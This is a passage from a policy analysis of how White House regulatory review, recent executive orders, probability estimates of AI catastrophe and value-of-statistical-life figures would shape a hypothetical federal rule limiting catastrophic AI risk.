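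Before White House review, an agency must now generally get its rule onto the Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned rules. Executive Order 14192, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), bars an agency from issuing a rule that is missing from the latest edition unless the law requires the rule or the OMB director approves it in writing. The director also decides what goes on the list. As of mid-2026, the government had not published a new edition since the one for spring 2025, which came out late, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026). An agency that took up AI risk between editions would need the director's written approval to issue any rule the law didn't require.

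### Moving AI oversight to a commission

For decades, one way to avoid White House review was to give a task to an independent regulatory commission, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members the president could not dismiss at will. Reagan's and Clinton's orders both exempted such commissions from review. Executive Order 14215, of February 2025, ended that exemption for everything except the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. Clark's guidance lists the agencies covered and adds any similar agency that Congress designates as independent, so a future AI commission would be subject to review from the start.

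The change is awkward for a body that decides by vote. Commissioners used to vote on a rule and publish statements for and against it. Now they vote to send a draft to OIRA, then vote again on the version that comes back. During the review, they may not reveal the draft's contents unless a statute requires disclosure. A commissioner who thought a proposed limit of 1 in 1,000 was far too loose could not quote the figure in public until the review ended.

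Congress could exempt an AI commission from OIRA review by statute. Without an exemption, how firmly the commission could resist OIRA would depend on whether the president can dismiss its members at will, the issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The closest existing model is probably the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long worked with small probabilities of very large accidents. It too must now submit its rules and guidance to OIRA, and Miranda McGuire of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance has been tracking how this affects its timetable.

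### Security exemptions and the Commerce Department's AI rules

Executive Order 12866 exempts from White House review rules that pertain to a "military or foreign affairs function" of the United States. The exemption excludes rules on government purchasing and on imports or exports of non-defence goods and services. Two AI rules from the Commerce Department show how much that exclusion covers.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report regularly on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters, including the results of safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The department could have claimed that the rule was exempt from review as a military function. OIRA would have had good grounds to insist on review anyway, because the proposal regulated private companies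 inside the United States, and a law's defence purpose does not make everything done under it military.

The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, with looser terms for close allies, and controlled exports of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most capable closed models. It had a stronger claim to the exemption, because deciding which countries may buy such technology is foreign policy. But the exemption does not cover rules on non-defence exports, and most of these chips are commercial products, so rules about them are still subject to review. The statute behind export rules exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its notice-and-comment and court review provisions, so OIRA may be the only outside body that examines the analysis before such a rule takes effect.

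Neither rule set a tolerable probability of catastrophe. President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting proposal in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. In May, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion rule, the department announced that it would rescind it.

The sample rule has a weaker claim to the exemption than either, since it limits a domestic danger from private companies.

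### Ten repeals and a cap on cost

Executive Order 14192, signed on 31 January 2025, reinstated the 2003 version of Circular A-4. Its main requirement is that an agency proposing a new rule identify at least ten existing rules for repeal. The savings from the repeals must cover the new rule's cost. For fiscal 2025, the order required agencies to bring the total cost of their new and repealed rules well below zero. From fiscal 2026, the OMB director sets an annual limit on that total for each agency, and a rule that exceeds the limit can go ahead only if the law requires it or the director approves.

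Many effects of a rule could be counted either as a benefit or as a negative cost. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark 2025) told agencies to keep counting each effect the way they traditionally have. If an agency has always counted medical savings from a safety rule as a benefit, for example, it cannot use them to reduce the rule's cost. Avoided deaths are benefits in every regulatory analysis, so they never enter the total that the cap limits.

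| Sample rule | Review under Order 12866 | Cap under Order 14192 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Expected deaths avoided, at $13 million each | $23.4 billion over 20 years | Not counted |
| Balance before discounting | $8.4 billion in favour | $15 billion to offset |

Agencies discount costs to 2024 at 7 percent, so $15 billion spent in 2027 would be entered as about $12.2 billion. Clark's guidance still requires agencies to weigh benefits under the older order, which favours the alternative with the largest net benefits. The two tests can conflict, because the cap favours the cheapest alternative regardless of how many people it leaves at risk.

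Even if a statute barred the agency from considering cost, as the one in *Whitman* did, the agency would still generally have to find offsets among its other rules. It also could not argue that Congress had imposed the $15 billion. The baseline for a rule that carries out a new statute is the world without that statute, so the whole cost counts.

The Commerce Department, which would regulate AI under the FRONTIER Act, would have trouble finding the offsets. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* lists nine deregulatory actions and no savings for Commerce in fiscal 2025, which is one action and $15 billion short of what the sample rule would need. Agencies may carry over surplus repeals and savings to later years, and the OMB director can let one agency use another's. The Treasury alone recorded $128.6 billion in savings that year, so the government could cover the sample rule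 if the White House wanted it to.

The ten-for-one count looks easier to meet than the cost requirement. OIRA counted 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones across the government in fiscal 2025, a ratio of 129 to 1. But the 646 include changes to guidance and other small actions, whereas a new rule counts only if it is significant and has a cost. The Competitive Enterprise Institute counted only significant rules published in the first half of 2026 and found 59 deregulatory and 28 regulatory, about two to one. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) examines whether the savings reported for 2025 reflect real deregulation or housekeeping.

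The White House still allows some expensive rules. American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) reported that four regulatory rules issued in 2026 had cost a total of about $41.6 billion, and that one of them, on renewable fuel, was the costliest under the order so far. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* (2026) later counted 13 such rules, costing $45.9 billion. The cap is therefore better understood as a test of whether the White House wants a rule than as a fixed limit on costs.

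On paper, the repeal order's security exemption is broader than Executive Order 12866's, covering national and homeland security as well as military and foreign affairs. Clark's guidance narrows it with two conditions, one of which is that the regulatory analysis must show that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit. The sample rule might meet that condition if the feared incident were a terrorist using a model to make a pathogen, but meeting it would be hard if the incident were an accident or a loss of control.

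The second condition is harder to meet. For a rule with the force of law, OIRA and the agency must agree that there is "good cause" to skip public notice and comment. The law normally allows this only where notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. A 20-year rule against a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk hardly looks like such a case, and the FRONTIER Act calls for notice and comment. An agency that claimed good cause to avoid the cap would also give developers an easy argument in court.

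Other exemptions mostly postpone the repeals. In an emergency, or when a statutory deadline is close, an agency can issue the rule first and find the repeals later. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline would qualify, but this flexibility may not extend to provisions the agency adds by choice, such as a tolerable probability, which the bill does not require. The surest way to avoid the repeals is political, because the OMB director must exempt any rule if the president's chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy requests it.

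### The argument over central review

John Graham, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, and Paul Noe, then an adviser there, make the fullest recent case for central review, and they acknowledge that their years in the office may bias them. They argue that an agency with one mission tends to lose sight of everything else, while OIRA sees every agency's analyses and keeps its career staff from one president to the next. They name AI among the subjects that will need several agencies to work together. Their argument is persuasive for a rule on catastrophe, because without a central reviewer the Commerce Department and the health department might assume different chances of an AI-assisted pandemic, and each could defend its own figure.

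The other main argument for White House review is that it makes a rule more likely to last. Since *Loper Bright*, courts have not deferred to an agency's reading of a statute, and a review by lawyers and economists from across the government can find weaknesses before an opponent does. Congress can also cancel a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, and the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same form" without new legislation. Presidents had signed 42 of these cancellations by 4 February 2026, 22 in President Trump's second term. If Congress cancelled a rule that set a tolerable probability of catastrophe, the agency might be unable to set another for many years.

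The record only partly supports this argument. Graham and Noe concede that cost-benefit analysis has no formal role in these votes and that Congress can cancel a rule whose benefits exceed its costs. Good analysis may well save a rule in court, but there is little reason to think it would stop a hostile majority in Congress from canceling the rule.

They also calculate that if OIRA makes a single $1 billion rule 10 percent better, the $100 million gain is more than ten times its yearly budget, which they put at under $10 million. The Congressional Research Service puts the 2025 budget at about $16 million, which lowers the return to about six times, still a good one. But the calculation ignores delay. Each 90-day review that holds up the sample rule keeps the country at the baseline risk for that time, which means about 22 expected deaths, valued at nearly $290 million. The wait would be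 easily justified if the review found a way to cut the rule's cost by a tenth, saving $1.5 billion, but a review that changed nothing would be a net loss.

OIRA may lack the staff to find such improvements in an AI rule. It had about 58 staff in 2025, down from 90 in 1981. Its transportation and security branch, the closest to AI safety by name, had about four.

The other objection is that a White House could loosen or tighten the tolerable probability for political reasons. The evidence is weak enough to defend many different numbers, so it could still find forecasts to support the change. Supporters of review see political control as a merit because it lets a president who answers to voters direct unelected regulators.

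Recent changes have also made review less even-handed. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2025 memo in which Clark cut the maximum review of deregulatory actions from 120 days to 28, or to 14 where an agency calls the old rule "facially unlawful". The memo encouraged agencies to justify such repeals with legal arguments instead of regulatory analysis, and to skip public comment. Susan Dudley, another former head of OIRA, worried that this would reduce "analytical rigor, interagency coordination, and accountability". Under these limits, a successor could clear the repeal of the sample rule in two weeks, after an agency had spent most of a year getting it through two reviews and a comment period.

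## Estimating the probability of catastrophe with and without the rule

An agency that sends OIRA a rule on AI catastrophe needs to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without the rule and with it in force. Only the difference counts as a benefit. The sample rule uses assumed figures for both, but a real agency would have to defend each with evidence. Since 2025, federal policy has also discouraged agencies from relying on worst-case scenarios.

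### What would happen anyway

Under the 2003 Circular A-4, the agency has to forecast the baseline by considering how the market will develop, what other governments will require and how well companies will obey existing laws.

For AI, several things lower the baseline probability of catastrophe. Developers want to avoid lawsuits and scandal, and the leading ones already publish safety frameworks. State laws impose their own duties, and six companies have made promises in the White House accord. But models become more capable every year, which could raise the baseline. The constant 1 in 1,000 used for the sample rule doesn't account for any of these factors.

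Suppose existing efforts would halve the baseline to 1 in 2,000 a year. The sample rule would still bring the chance down to 1 in 10,000, but that would be a reduction of 4 in 10,000 instead of 9. The rule would prevent an expected 40 deaths a year instead of 90, and its yearly benefit would drop from $1.17 billion to $520 million. The benefit falls by slightly more than half because the baseline is halved but the limit stays the same. Over 20 years, the undiscounted benefit would total $10.4 billion, well below the $15 billion cost. Before discounting, the rule breaks even at a baseline of roughly 1 in 1,500 a year.

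The baseline also applies to costs. If developers would have spent $5 billion of the $15 billion anyway, the rule costs only $10 billion and just about passes at the lower baseline. An agency that subtracts voluntary safety work from the rule's costs must also subtract the risk reduction from that work from the rule's benefits.

Voluntary promises are hard to include in the baseline because companies can drop them. Suppose the White House accord would halve the risk if companies kept to it, and the agency estimates a 50% chance that they will. The baseline risk then averages 7.5 in 10,000, and the rule prevents an expected 65 deaths a year, worth $845 million. Before discounting, that comes to $16.9 billion over 20 years, slightly more than the cost. Circular A-4 tells agencies to consider more than one baseline when the choice makes a large difference, and here it determines whether the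 rule passes.

State laws stay in the baseline even if a new federal statute would displace them, because the baseline is the world without that statute. If an agency replaced strong state duties with a weaker federal list of safeguards, an honest analysis could show that the rule increased the risk of catastrophe.

### Where a probability can come from

The most familiar figures come from surveys of AI researchers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, which was higher because a minority gave very high numbers. When organizers asked the audience at a Harvard event a similar question, the mean was 50.5 percent. People who attend a talk on AI risk are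 not a random sample, and an agency that relied on a survey would have to explain why its respondents were the right people to ask.

Forecasting tournaments try to improve on this by having participants exchange arguments and by including superforecasters, people with good records on other questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, even after months of argument, the median expert on AI put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent.

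Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to collect and compare judgements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Catastrophe meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage to institutions on the scale of a civilization. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the experts on average estimated a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe within five years if governments and companies added no new AI safeguards. The 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent reflects uncertainty about the panel's average, not the spread of individual estimates.

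The experts also considered a world with "pragmatic mitigations", and still put all 24 risks above 5 percent and five of them above 10 percent. If the risks were independent, this would imply at least a 71 percent chance of some catastrophe within five years. The categories overlap, so the implied figure is lower, but it still looks high. People who have to spread their probability over a five-point scale may put too much on the highest point. Saeri and colleagues present the results as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

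The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* comes much closer to the sample rule. It reports estimates by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters of the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, their estimate for 2028 should have been closer to 1.5 percent.

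These experts also estimated the effect of safeguards. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if developers kept their models closed and blocked attempts to get around safeguards, and if the law made gene-synthesis companies screen customers and orders. That reduction, 85 in 10,000, is more than nine times the sample rule's. An AI rule could produce only part of that reduction, because screening gene orders would take a separate rule. The study's definition also includes deaths outside the United States. If 100,000 deaths were spread evenly over the world's population, about 4,000 would be American, and the safeguards would save an expected 35 American lives a year.

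New evidence can change such forecasts. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks in a randomized trial run by the research group Active Site. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They thought an outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. An agency could commission such trials and revise its baseline as models improve. It should probably consult superforecasters as well as biologists, since superforecasters predicted the trial's results better than the biosecurity and virology experts did.

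Scenario models break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts with the share of science graduates who could make a dangerous pathogen. If AI raised that share by ten percentage points and also helped with planning an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. The report equates this to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic. An agency that used this probability but kept the sample rule's figure of 100,000 deaths would therefore leave out most of the harm. Such a model lets OIRA or a court question each step, but some of its inputs are themselves expert judgements, so it does not independently confirm the surveys.

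Insurers also price events that have never happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one team write detailed AI catastrophe scenarios and that underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and damage of each. The proposal builds on a standard insurance model that combines how often events occur with how much each one costs, much as the sample rule's arithmetic does.

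Carpenter and colleagues cite the federal terrorism insurance programme as a precedent. In 2024, it had insurers estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Insurers did not have to estimate the probability of the attack, so the precedent is weakest on the number an AI regulator most needs. Carpenter and colleagues also stress that nobody can list every way AI might cause a catastrophe, so any total leaves out scenarios nobody has imagined.

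Insurance premiums could provide a market estimate of the risk, but they would probably be too low. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks and that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers. A developer also has little reason to insure against damage beyond what would bankrupt it.

### Fitting the estimates to a rule

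Spreading each multi-year figure evenly over its period gives a rough comparison with the sample rule.

| Source | Outcome | Yearly chance per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample rule, baseline | AI incident killing 100,000 Americans | 10 |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Human extinction from AI | 0.5 |
| 2022 tournament, experts | Human extinction from AI | 4 |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 15, or 100 with more capable AI |
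| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 | 30, or 150 with more capable AI |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 470 |

The highest figure is nearly a thousand times the lowest, largely because the studies asked about different events. Extinction would far exceed the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 51 deaths or serious injuries, so an estimate of its probability gives a minimum for the chance of a catastrophe under the Act, but it does not help estimate the chance of incidents that kill hundreds or thousands. Thresholds can differ widely even within one study. At a VSL of $13 million, the Delphi definition's $100 billion threshold is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths, while its other threshold is a million deaths.

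The 2023 survey is missing from the table because its question had no end date. If the researchers who answered had the next 20 years in mind, their median of 5 percent comes to about 26 in 10,000 a year. If they were thinking of a century, it comes to about 5 in 10,000 a year. The survey could therefore support a figure well above the sample rule's baseline or only half as high.

Few studies estimate how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk. The epidemic study estimates the effect of a package of measures, and the Delphi study estimates the effect of mitigations in general. The Delphi study's business-as-usual case also leaves out new safeguards that companies or states would adopt without a federal rule, which a Circular A-4 baseline would include.

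A numerical limit avoids this problem only if developers can measure their own risk. If they underestimate it by a factor of three, a limit of 1 in 10,000 will leave a true chance of 3 in 10,000, and the rule will save 70 lives a year instead of 90.

In 2006 the EPA asked twelve experts how strongly fine particles affect death rates, and its regulatory analysis showed the benefits implied by each expert's answer. An AI agency could handle disagreement among forecasters in the same way, by calculating net benefits separately for each credible forecast. But the EPA's experts had large studies of actual deaths to draw on, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have nothing comparable. This method also leaves open whether an agency should use such poorly known probabilities at all.

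### Federal rules on evidence

The Information Quality Act, passed in 2000, required OMB to set standards for the quality and objectivity of information that agencies publish. It also lets affected people ask an agency to correct its information, so a developer could challenge an estimated probability of catastrophe that it thought was too high. Courts have generally refused to enforce the Act directly, but an error in the estimate could still help the developer in a lawsuit against the rule.

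OMB's 2004 peer-review bulletin requires experts to review important scientific information before an agency publishes it. The strictest requirements apply to "highly influential scientific assessments", which can include health and safety risk assessments, according to *NCA5 HISA Implementation*, a guide to the rules from the climate research institute NCICS. An assessment can qualify if its impact could exceed $500 million in a year, or if it is novel or controversial. An official estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe would meet both tests. The bulletin exempts a regulatory analysis that goes through OIRA, but not the data and models behind it, so the agency would need outside reviewers for its probability model. Many of the people best qualified to review it work for AI developers or receive funding from them.

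Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (May 2025), would also apply to forecasts of AI risk, because it covers "probability and statistics" as well as the natural and social sciences. Officials must document uncertainties, including how these carry through a model, and judge evidence by its quality and relevance. As far as practicable, agencies must also publish the data and models behind influential findings. The order's exceptions for national security and confidential business information would probably cover much of the best evidence about frontier models.

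Section 4(e) matters most for catastrophes. It requires officials to be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are, and allows them to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only "where required by law or otherwise pertinent to the agency's action". The order sets no probability threshold for "highly unlikely".

The order gives two examples of what the White House wanted to stop. In the first, a fisheries agency used a worst-case projection for right whales that, according to the order, the agency itself thought was very likely wrong. The D.C. Circuit rejected that approach in 2023. The order also says agencies used RCP 8.5, a climate scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions, even though its assumptions about coal were highly unlikely.

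### The climate proposal and what it means for AI

On 25 August 2026 the administration proposed amending the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a 2023 federal report that agencies use in planning. Under the proposal, agencies are not to treat RCP 8.5 and similar scenarios as "expected, likely, baseline, business-as-usual, central, or policy-relevant" (Frazin 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*). Matthew Wielicki, who directs the federal climate research programme, defended the proposal in an interview with Olohan (*White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares For Real-World Policy*). Agencies could still cite findings from these scenarios with a disclaimer, but could not use the scenarios as the baseline for regulations.

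The administration has a scientific basis for part of this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in April a group of scientists who evaluate emissions scenarios wrote that the old high-end scenario had become implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. The climate scientist Bob Kopp agrees that the scenario is not a central forecast. His *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026) cites projections that give a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding the scenario's level of warming influence in 2100. But Kopp objects that an improbable scenario can still matter for policy, since engineers and bank regulators routinely plan for events they don't expect.

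Dessler (2026), in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, checked all 98 passages of the assessment that mention the scenarios and found none that called them business as usual. Dessler also ran a climate model 841 times with much lower emissions. In 0.5 percent of those runs, the world warmed more than it typically does under the very high scenario, so such temperatures remain possible even if that scenario's emissions are implausible. Similarly, any one detailed story of how an AI system kills 100,000 people is very unlikely, but the chance that an AI system kills that many people in some way is higher. An agency should therefore state the probability of the outcome and use the stories only as illustrations.

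The proposal also treats the two extremes differently. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*, point out that it adds no caveat to the most optimistic scenario, which Kopp considers even less likely than the worst one. An agency regulating AI under similar instructions might have to justify a pessimistic forecast at length, yet be free to assume that every company will keep its voluntary promises. The order's requirement to state an assumption's likelihood applies equally to both.

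If agencies treated AI catastrophe as the proposal treats RCP 8.5, a ban on calling it the "expected" or "baseline" future would have little effect on the case for the sample rule. The rule's baseline already assumes a 99.9 percent chance each year that no such incident happens. Calling catastrophe not "policy-relevant" would weaken the case far more, because the analysis would then leave out the 1 in 1,000 chance and count no benefits from the rule.

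The text of Executive Order 14303 does not support that second reading. A statute that directed an agency to limit catastrophic risk would require it to consider unlikely catastrophes, and these are plainly pertinent to a rule meant to prevent them. A scenario is also hard to call overly precautionary when the analysis weights it only by its stated probability. The order does not cover the non-scientific parts of a decision, so it leaves open how much risk the country should tolerate. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on unlikely accidents in *New York v. NRC* supports the same conclusion.

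The better reading is that the agency may use a catastrophe scenario but must state and defend its probability. The order poses a greater risk to an agency that picks the most alarming forecast. If the agency adopted the Delphi panel's 21.5 percent as its baseline and played down the tournament and the epidemic study, it would repeat the fisheries agency's mistake. Showing the range and explaining the weight given to each source would be safer.

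In practice, the administration decides which reading prevails. The order gives outsiders no right to sue, and a political appointee in each agency oversees complaints about violations. An agency head can ask the OMB director for a waiver and has sole discretion over how far the order applies to national security matters. The climate proposal suggests that the White House does not always follow its own evidence rules. State attorneys general complained that the proposal named no authors, showed no sign of peer review and allowed only 15 days for comment, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* (2026).

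## Putting a dollar value on mass deaths

After estimating how much a rule lowers the chance of catastrophe, an agency still has to value the deaths the rule would avoid. The sample rule uses a VSL of $13 million for each death. That figure is based on studies of small risks to individuals, mostly at work. Applying it to 100,000 deaths in one incident, or to human extinction, goes well beyond what those studies measured.

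### From wages to a VSL

Suppose 10,000 workers each take a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year, and each earns $1,300 more than in similar but safer work. On average, the extra risk will kill one of them. Together they receive $13 million for the risk, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $13 million. This does not mean that any of them agreed to die for $13 million, and EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* warns against that misreading.

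Real wage data are messier, so economists compare pay across many jobs with different death rates and use statistics to remove the effects of education, experience and industry. They attribute the remaining difference in pay to danger. The estimate can be wrong if workers misjudge their risks, or if dangerous jobs also pay more because they are dirty or remote.

The alternative is a survey that asks people what they would pay for something like a slightly safer car. Surveys can cover risks that no job carries, but respondents don't actually pay, and their answers often barely change when the risk reduction is much larger.

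### The official figures

The EPA still relies on 26 estimates of the value of a statistical life published between 1974 and 1991, 21 based on wages and five on surveys. They range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) fits a distribution to them and uses its mean, $10.7 million, as the default. It also notes that the studies may reflect outdated preferences. Adjusted for inflation since 2022, the default is about $11.8 million.

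The Transportation Department (DOT) uses a higher number. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with figures updated since) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The 2012 figure was $9.1 million, and the whole increase comes from inflation and higher real incomes.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) bases its VSL on a 2016 literature review that put it between $4.2 million and $13.7 million in 2013 dollars. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) updates that range to $6.6 million to $21.5 million for deaths avoided in 2026, with a central value of $14.1 million.

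| VSL used | Value | Sample rule's yearly benefit | Over 20 years, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS, low | $6.6 million | $0.59 billion | $11.9 billion |
| EPA, at 2025 prices | about $11.8 million | $1.06 billion | $21.2 billion |
| Sample rule | $13 million | $1.17 billion | $23.4 billion |
| HHS, central | $14.1 million | $1.27 billion | $25.4 billion |
| DOT | $14.2 million | $1.28 billion | $25.6 billion |
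| HHS, high | $21.5 million | $1.94 billion | $38.7 billion |

The sample rule avoids an expected 90 deaths a year, or 1,800 over its life, at a cost of $15 billion, or $8.3 million per death avoided. Before discounting, the rule passes a cost-benefit test at every department's central value for a statistical life and fails only at the bottom of the HHS range.

The economist Kip Viscusi, whose own wage studies are among the EPA's 26, reviewed the draft of the 2023 Circular A-4 for OMB. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025), Viscusi advises agencies to rely on wage studies that use the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a federal count of workplace deaths. As far as Viscusi knows, only DOT relies exclusively on such studies. Older data measured job risks badly, and researchers using them tended to publish only the results that looked plausible.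 This selection may have inflated the VSL by 70 to 80 percent. Viscusi thinks it is so widespread in survey studies that agencies should not use them for ordinary fatal risks.

All the EPA's studies predate the census. If they overstate the VSL by 75 percent, correcting for that would lower the EPA's figure from $11.8 million to about $6.7 million, and the sample rule would fail. But DOT's figure, which comes from the better data, is higher than the EPA's, so there is little reason to think the true value is that low.

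Viscusi also recommends using the same VSL for everyone, whatever their age, income or race, even though willingness to pay differs between groups. Agencies often assume that the VSL grows as fast as earnings. HHS makes this assumption and raises its VSL by 1.117 percent a year, which would add about $2.9 billion to the sample rule's benefits over 20 years. Most of the American estimates that Viscusi cites suggest that the VSL grows only about half as fast as earnings, which would halve that increase.

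### When an agency stops counting

An agency can also decline to put any dollar value on deaths. For decades the EPA put a dollar value on the deaths that cleaner air prevents, and that value made up most of the monetised benefits of many air rules. In January 2026 it stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone, in a rule that tightened nitrogen oxide limits for some new gas turbines and loosened them for others.

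In the rule's economic analysis, EPA (2026) wrote that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected especially to multiplying tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, since the harm from a ton depends on where people live and on local weather and chemistry. The agency will keep reporting tons of emissions but will not convert them into money until it is confident in its models.

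The analysis for this rule therefore shows net savings to turbine operators of $34 million to $87 million through 2032, at a 3 percent discount rate, but no dollar figure for health. The stricter 2024 proposal came with an estimate of up to $670 million in long-term health benefits, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The EPA later took the same approach when it repealed mercury and toxic emission standards for power plants. The analysis for that repeal gives cost savings in dollars but no comparable figure for benefits, according to National Law Review.

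The EPA denies that it is ignoring deaths. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026), "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering." In May the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, told Congress that the agency was working on a new figure that its science advisers would support (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says*, 2026). Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimates that repealing standards for cars and power plants forgoes about $780 billion in air-quality benefits.

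The EPA's reasoning would apply more strongly to AI, where forecasters have much less data. An agency that followed the EPA's example could report how much the sample rule lowers the yearly chance of an incident, and list the $15 billion cost without a dollar estimate of the benefits.

But imprecision is a reason to give a range, and the EPA names alternatives such as sensitivity analysis. Leaving the dollar value blank would also be hard to defend in court after *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA*. An agency that distrusts every VSL can still publish the cost per expected death avoided, $8.3 million, and let readers judge whether that is too much. Calculating that figure doesn't require a VSL.

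### What happens when everyone is at risk

The sample rule lowers the average American's chance of dying in an AI incident by about 1 in 3.8 million a year. At a VSL of $13 million, that reduction is worth $3.44 to each person, an amount almost anyone could afford to pay. Multiplied by 340 million people, it comes to the $1.17 billion.

If the incident would instead kill every American, the same cut of 9 in 10,000 in its yearly chance would be worth $11,700 a person, or about $4 trillion a year for the country, some 13 percent of GDP. Kearsley puts the median wage at $24.43 an hour, or about $51,000 for a full-time year. To pay for the cut, a single worker on that wage would have to give up nearly a quarter of their pre-tax income, and a parent also paying for two children would have to give up more than two-thirds.

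At $13 million each, 340 million deaths come to $4.4 quadrillion, roughly 25 times the wealth of all American households and far more than they could pay to be saved. The multiplication assumes that people would give up their last dollar as readily as their first. The wage studies don't support that assumption, because nobody in them was close to their last dollar.

A simple model shows where the error begins. Suppose a person has W dollars to spend over a lifetime, each one percent of which matters equally to them. For small risks their VSL is V. The most they would pay to remove a chance r of dying is then

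W × (1 − e^(−rV/W)).

With W at $2 million and V at $13 million, the results are as follows.

| Chance of death removed | VSL multiplied by the chance | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| 1 in 100 | $130,000 | $126,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.3 million | $956,000 |
| Certain death | $13 million | just under $2 million |

So the correction depends on how much a rule changes each person's risk, and not directly on how many people would die. If the incident would kill every American, the rule would lower each person's risk by about 1.8 percentage points over 20 years. Straight multiplication values that reduction at $234,000 a person. The model values it at about $221,000, or 6 percent less. Americans could not pay $4.4 quadrillion to avoid certain death, but when an agency multiplies that figure by a small enough probability, the product is close to what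 they would pay. The model assumes that people can spread the payment over their whole lives. Someone who had to pay each year out of current wages would reach the limit much sooner.

### Dread and simultaneous deaths

People may also value some deaths differently from others. The EPA lists eight features that affect how people see a risk, including whether they chose it, whether they can control it, and whether it is ordinary or catastrophic. An AI incident would be frightening on most of these counts, which might seem to justify a VSL above $13 million.

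The evidence for a premium is thin. The EPA's science advisers concluded that the research could support adjusting the value of a life only for the delay before the risk falls and for growth in incomes. The agency confines other adjustments to sensitivity analysis. In a British survey published in 1995, the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes found that people valued safety on the London Underground about 50 percent more highly than safety on the roads. They attributed this to passengers' lack of control and found that the number of people who might die together mattered little.

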